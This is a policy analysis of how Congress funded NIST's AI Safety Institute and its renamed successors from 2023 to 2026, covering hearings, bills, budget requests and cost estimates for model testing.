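In the opening statement, Lucas argued for giving an overstretched NIST more time for its AI work, which he said "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right". He did not ask for more money, mention that Congress had cut NIST's budget two months earlier, or name any AI task that NIST should give up. He listed AI among the research areas NIST had to prioritize, and he expected the agency to produce more guidance on generative AI. Extending the deadlines was up to the White House, which had set them.

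Lucas had been more willing to discuss money five months earlier, in December 2023, when he, Lofgren and four colleagues wrote to NIST about the AI Safety Institute and called for a "well-resourced effort". They also criticized the quality of AI safety research and questioned how the institute would award grants. These concerns are connected because an institute with few staff can get research done quickly by paying outsiders, but a hasty grant process wastes money if much of the outside research is poor. The letter is consistent with the opening statement, since Lucas wanted NIST to do the work carefully and to have enough money for it. Neither document settled how much was enough or where the money would come from.

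### The first $10 million

In January 2024 two Republican and two Democratic senators asked the Senate's appropriators for $10 million to set up the institute, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). Stevens and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the Science Committee, announced a matching House letter on 22 February. They wanted Congress to add the $10 million to NIST's budget to help pay for specialists in measuring what AI models can do and in red teaming, or attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The money would also support a joint research center and the institute's consortium of outside organizations.

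*Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024) lists three Democrats and three Republicans as signers, but not Lucas. That doesn't mean he opposed the request, since a chairman can speak to the appropriators without signing a group letter, and in September he co-sponsored a bill that authorized the same amount.

In March, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute, but FedScoop reported that the money was not additional. NIST had to take it from a research account that Congress was cutting. The four senators still welcomed the "initial funding" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

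If the institute took its full $10 million, the rest of NIST's own research had $847.2 million, a cut of 4.9% instead of 3.7%. If NIST also moved the full $8.5 million to its vulnerability database, the rest of its research lost about $52 million, or 5.8%. These cuts are upper limits, because some of the institute's work may have replaced AI research that NIST was already doing.

The trade-off Lucas warned about in May had begun in March. He attributed the risk to the duties in the executive order, but Congress, with his vote, decided to pay for the institute out of NIST's existing research.

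### The $50 million question

For fiscal year 2025 the White House asked for much more. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced that April that more than 80 companies, universities and other groups had urged Congress to fund NIST's AI work, including the institute. Lucas was more cautious, asking Locascio in written questions after the May hearing to "elaborate on the need for a $50 million price tag" for the institute. The wording sounds skeptical, but he did not oppose the request or suggest a lower figure.

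NIST answered that $40.1 million would go to the institute and the other $9.9 million to AI research in its laboratories. The $50 million total was an increase of $41.7 million, which implies earlier funding of about $8.3 million. The institute planned to pilot tests of the most advanced models before their release, and the extra money would turn the pilot into a reliable testing operation. Institute staff would develop ways to test what models could do in areas such as cyber operations and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear development. They would also study how models use software tools, whether the models harm people, and how well their safeguards work.

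NIST described the work well but did not adequately justify the $40.1 million. It cited the billions that companies and foreign governments were investing in AI, an argument that would also have supported $20 million or $200 million, and did not break the total down into staff, computing and other costs.

An earlier proposal from the AI company Anthropic was more specific. The company recommended 22 more positions and $15 million more for NIST's AI program, which would have doubled the program's staff from its 2023 level.

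Just after warning NIST not to rush, Lucas asked why the institute had not published its "vision document", a statement of its aims, before 21 May, the day before the hearing. The White House had published its budget request in March, so Congress had seen the requested funding about ten weeks before it saw the document. NIST explained that the institute's director had been in the job only since 7 February and had needed time to build a team and consult outsiders.

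Congress kept funding for NIST's own programs flat in 2025, so money for any growth at the institute had to come from other NIST work or from outside the yearly budget.

### The bill to put the institute into law

The executive branch had set up the institute without a law, so a later administration could close it without asking Congress. On 9 September 2024 Obernolte introduced H.R. 9497, with Lucas, Lofgren and Ted Lieu of California as co-sponsors, to establish a similar body by law. The *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability at NIST to evaluate AI systems, study how to measure their safety and help develop voluntary standards. The center would have had no power to regulate companies or make them share data, and no government agency could have used the data they did share to regulate them.

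The center would last six years, but the bill authorized money only for the first year, $10 million for 2025. That was the most Congress had let the institute spend in 2024 and a quarter of what the White House wanted for it. Some other provisions matched Lucas's concerns by requiring NIST to avoid duplicating its laboratories' work and to report to Congress every year on the center's budget, goals and measures of success, but the bill did not relieve NIST of any duties.

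The committee took up H.R. 9497 and eight other AI bills on 11 September. Lucas said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup* that none of the nine would "impose regulations and burdensome requirements". He said the new center would help set standards so that global AI development "reflects our values", and did not mention its funding. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* that the committee approved an amended version of H.R. 9497 by voice vote.

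Anthropic, Google and OpenAI endorsed the bill, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already approved a similar one. In October more than 60 companies and other organizations urged congressional leaders to agree on a final version, with the money to carry it out, before the end of the year. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, was among the signers.

The bill went no further than the September vote, which House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists as the last action. The Congressional Budget Office sent its cost estimate only on 18 December (CBO's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024)), about two weeks before that Congress ended. The bill then lapsed, and Lucas's term as chairman ended at the same time.

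### The proposal for a NIST foundation

Another bill from the same Congress, the EPIC Act, would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could raise money from companies and philanthropies to support the agency's work. Congress did not pass it in 2024, and members reintroduced it in the next Congress.

One argument for a foundation is that it could act faster than NIST, which struggles to match private salaries and has slow purchasing rules. A foundation could pay for fellowships, prize competitions and quick evaluations of new models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already has such a foundation, which has raised $2.2 billion since 1995.

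The main objection is that donors may expect something in return. Critics accused the National Football League of trying to influence who would carry out a government study of brain disease that it was funding. Coca-Cola gave the CDC's foundation money for research on obesity and diet. The problem could be worse at NIST, because the AI companies with the most money to give also make the models it tests. The Federation of American Scientists proposed that the foundation ban anonymous gifts and give donors no say in how it manages projects. Those rules would help, but NIST might still hesitate to publish a harsh result about a company whose money it relied on.

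### CAISI's names and duties

The institute survived the change of president, narrowly avoiding major cuts in early 2025 while the Department of Government Efficiency was shrinking agencies, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead. MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for an advocacy group that had backed the institute, that its "core mission" would continue. The center did continue testing, but Lutnick also moved its focus toward national security and foreign AI.

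In May 2026 NIST also removed the word "safety" from the name of the institute's consortium and said the group would now focus on innovation and adoption, The National (2026) reported. That September President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, although NIST still uses the older name in places.

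NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties, which include much of what NIST described to Lucas in 2024. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also compares American and foreign systems, looks for backdoors in models from rival countries, and opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The center is also seeking comments until February 2027 on NIST's draft guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI.

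The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan gave the center more work, though the plan's recommendations are not legally binding. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors a larger CAISI, sorts the center's tasks into four groups: bringing AI experts into government, developing tests and standards, monitoring new models, and sharing the results with industry and other countries.

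### What CAISI has and what it needs

CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026. Up to $10 million came from that year's appropriation, the same limit as in 2024. The rest was half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. Without an increase, CAISI's funding would fall to about $10 million in 2027.

The Institute for Progress estimated the cost of the center's tasks by interviewing people at AI testing organizations and comparing staff numbers with those of similar bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute. It assumed that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing.

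| Proposal or estimate | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI's funding in FY2026 | about $15m |
| Authorization in H.R. 9363, a 2026 bill | $20m |
| Institute for Progress estimate for a limited center | $26m |
| White House request for FY2027 | $27m |
| Institute for Progress estimate for a fully equipped center | $84m |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100m |

A limited center could run basic tests on new models but would have to skip many secondary tasks. The full $84 million includes $52 million for the four groups of tasks, mostly for technical staff. The rest is for support staff, computing, contracts and overheads. The estimate is rough because it applies one salary to everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. But it does break down the spending, which NIST's answer to Lucas did not.

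The Institute for Progress suggests that if Congress doesn't provide the money, NIST could take some of it from its research account. The institute estimates that this account holds about $1.1 billion and that roughly 70% of it is flexible. The total probably includes earmarks, which NIST cannot redirect. If NIST raised CAISI's funding from $15 million to $84 million by drawing only on its own laboratory programs, those programs would lose about 8% of their 2026 funding. Lucas described the same danger in 2024, on a much smaller scale.

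In June 2026 the Science Committee again took up the question of giving the center a legal basis. The new bill, H.R. 9363, would rename it once more, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) authorizes $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the White House requested for 2027. It also lets the center hire up to 15 experts under special rules that allow higher pay, though the center could hire other staff in the usual way.

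Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient". He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove the limit on experts, but withdrew both, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He admitted it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". Two years after Lucas asked NIST to justify its $50 million, the committee still had not agreed on a figure.

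Lucas's successor as chairman, Brian Babin, was more openly in favor of spending. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, he said the center's funding should "perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments", but he did not want the amount to endanger the bill and promised to work on it later. The House Science Committee then approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0, with the $20 million unchanged. Lucas, who had left the committee, was not one of the five members who introduced the bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026).
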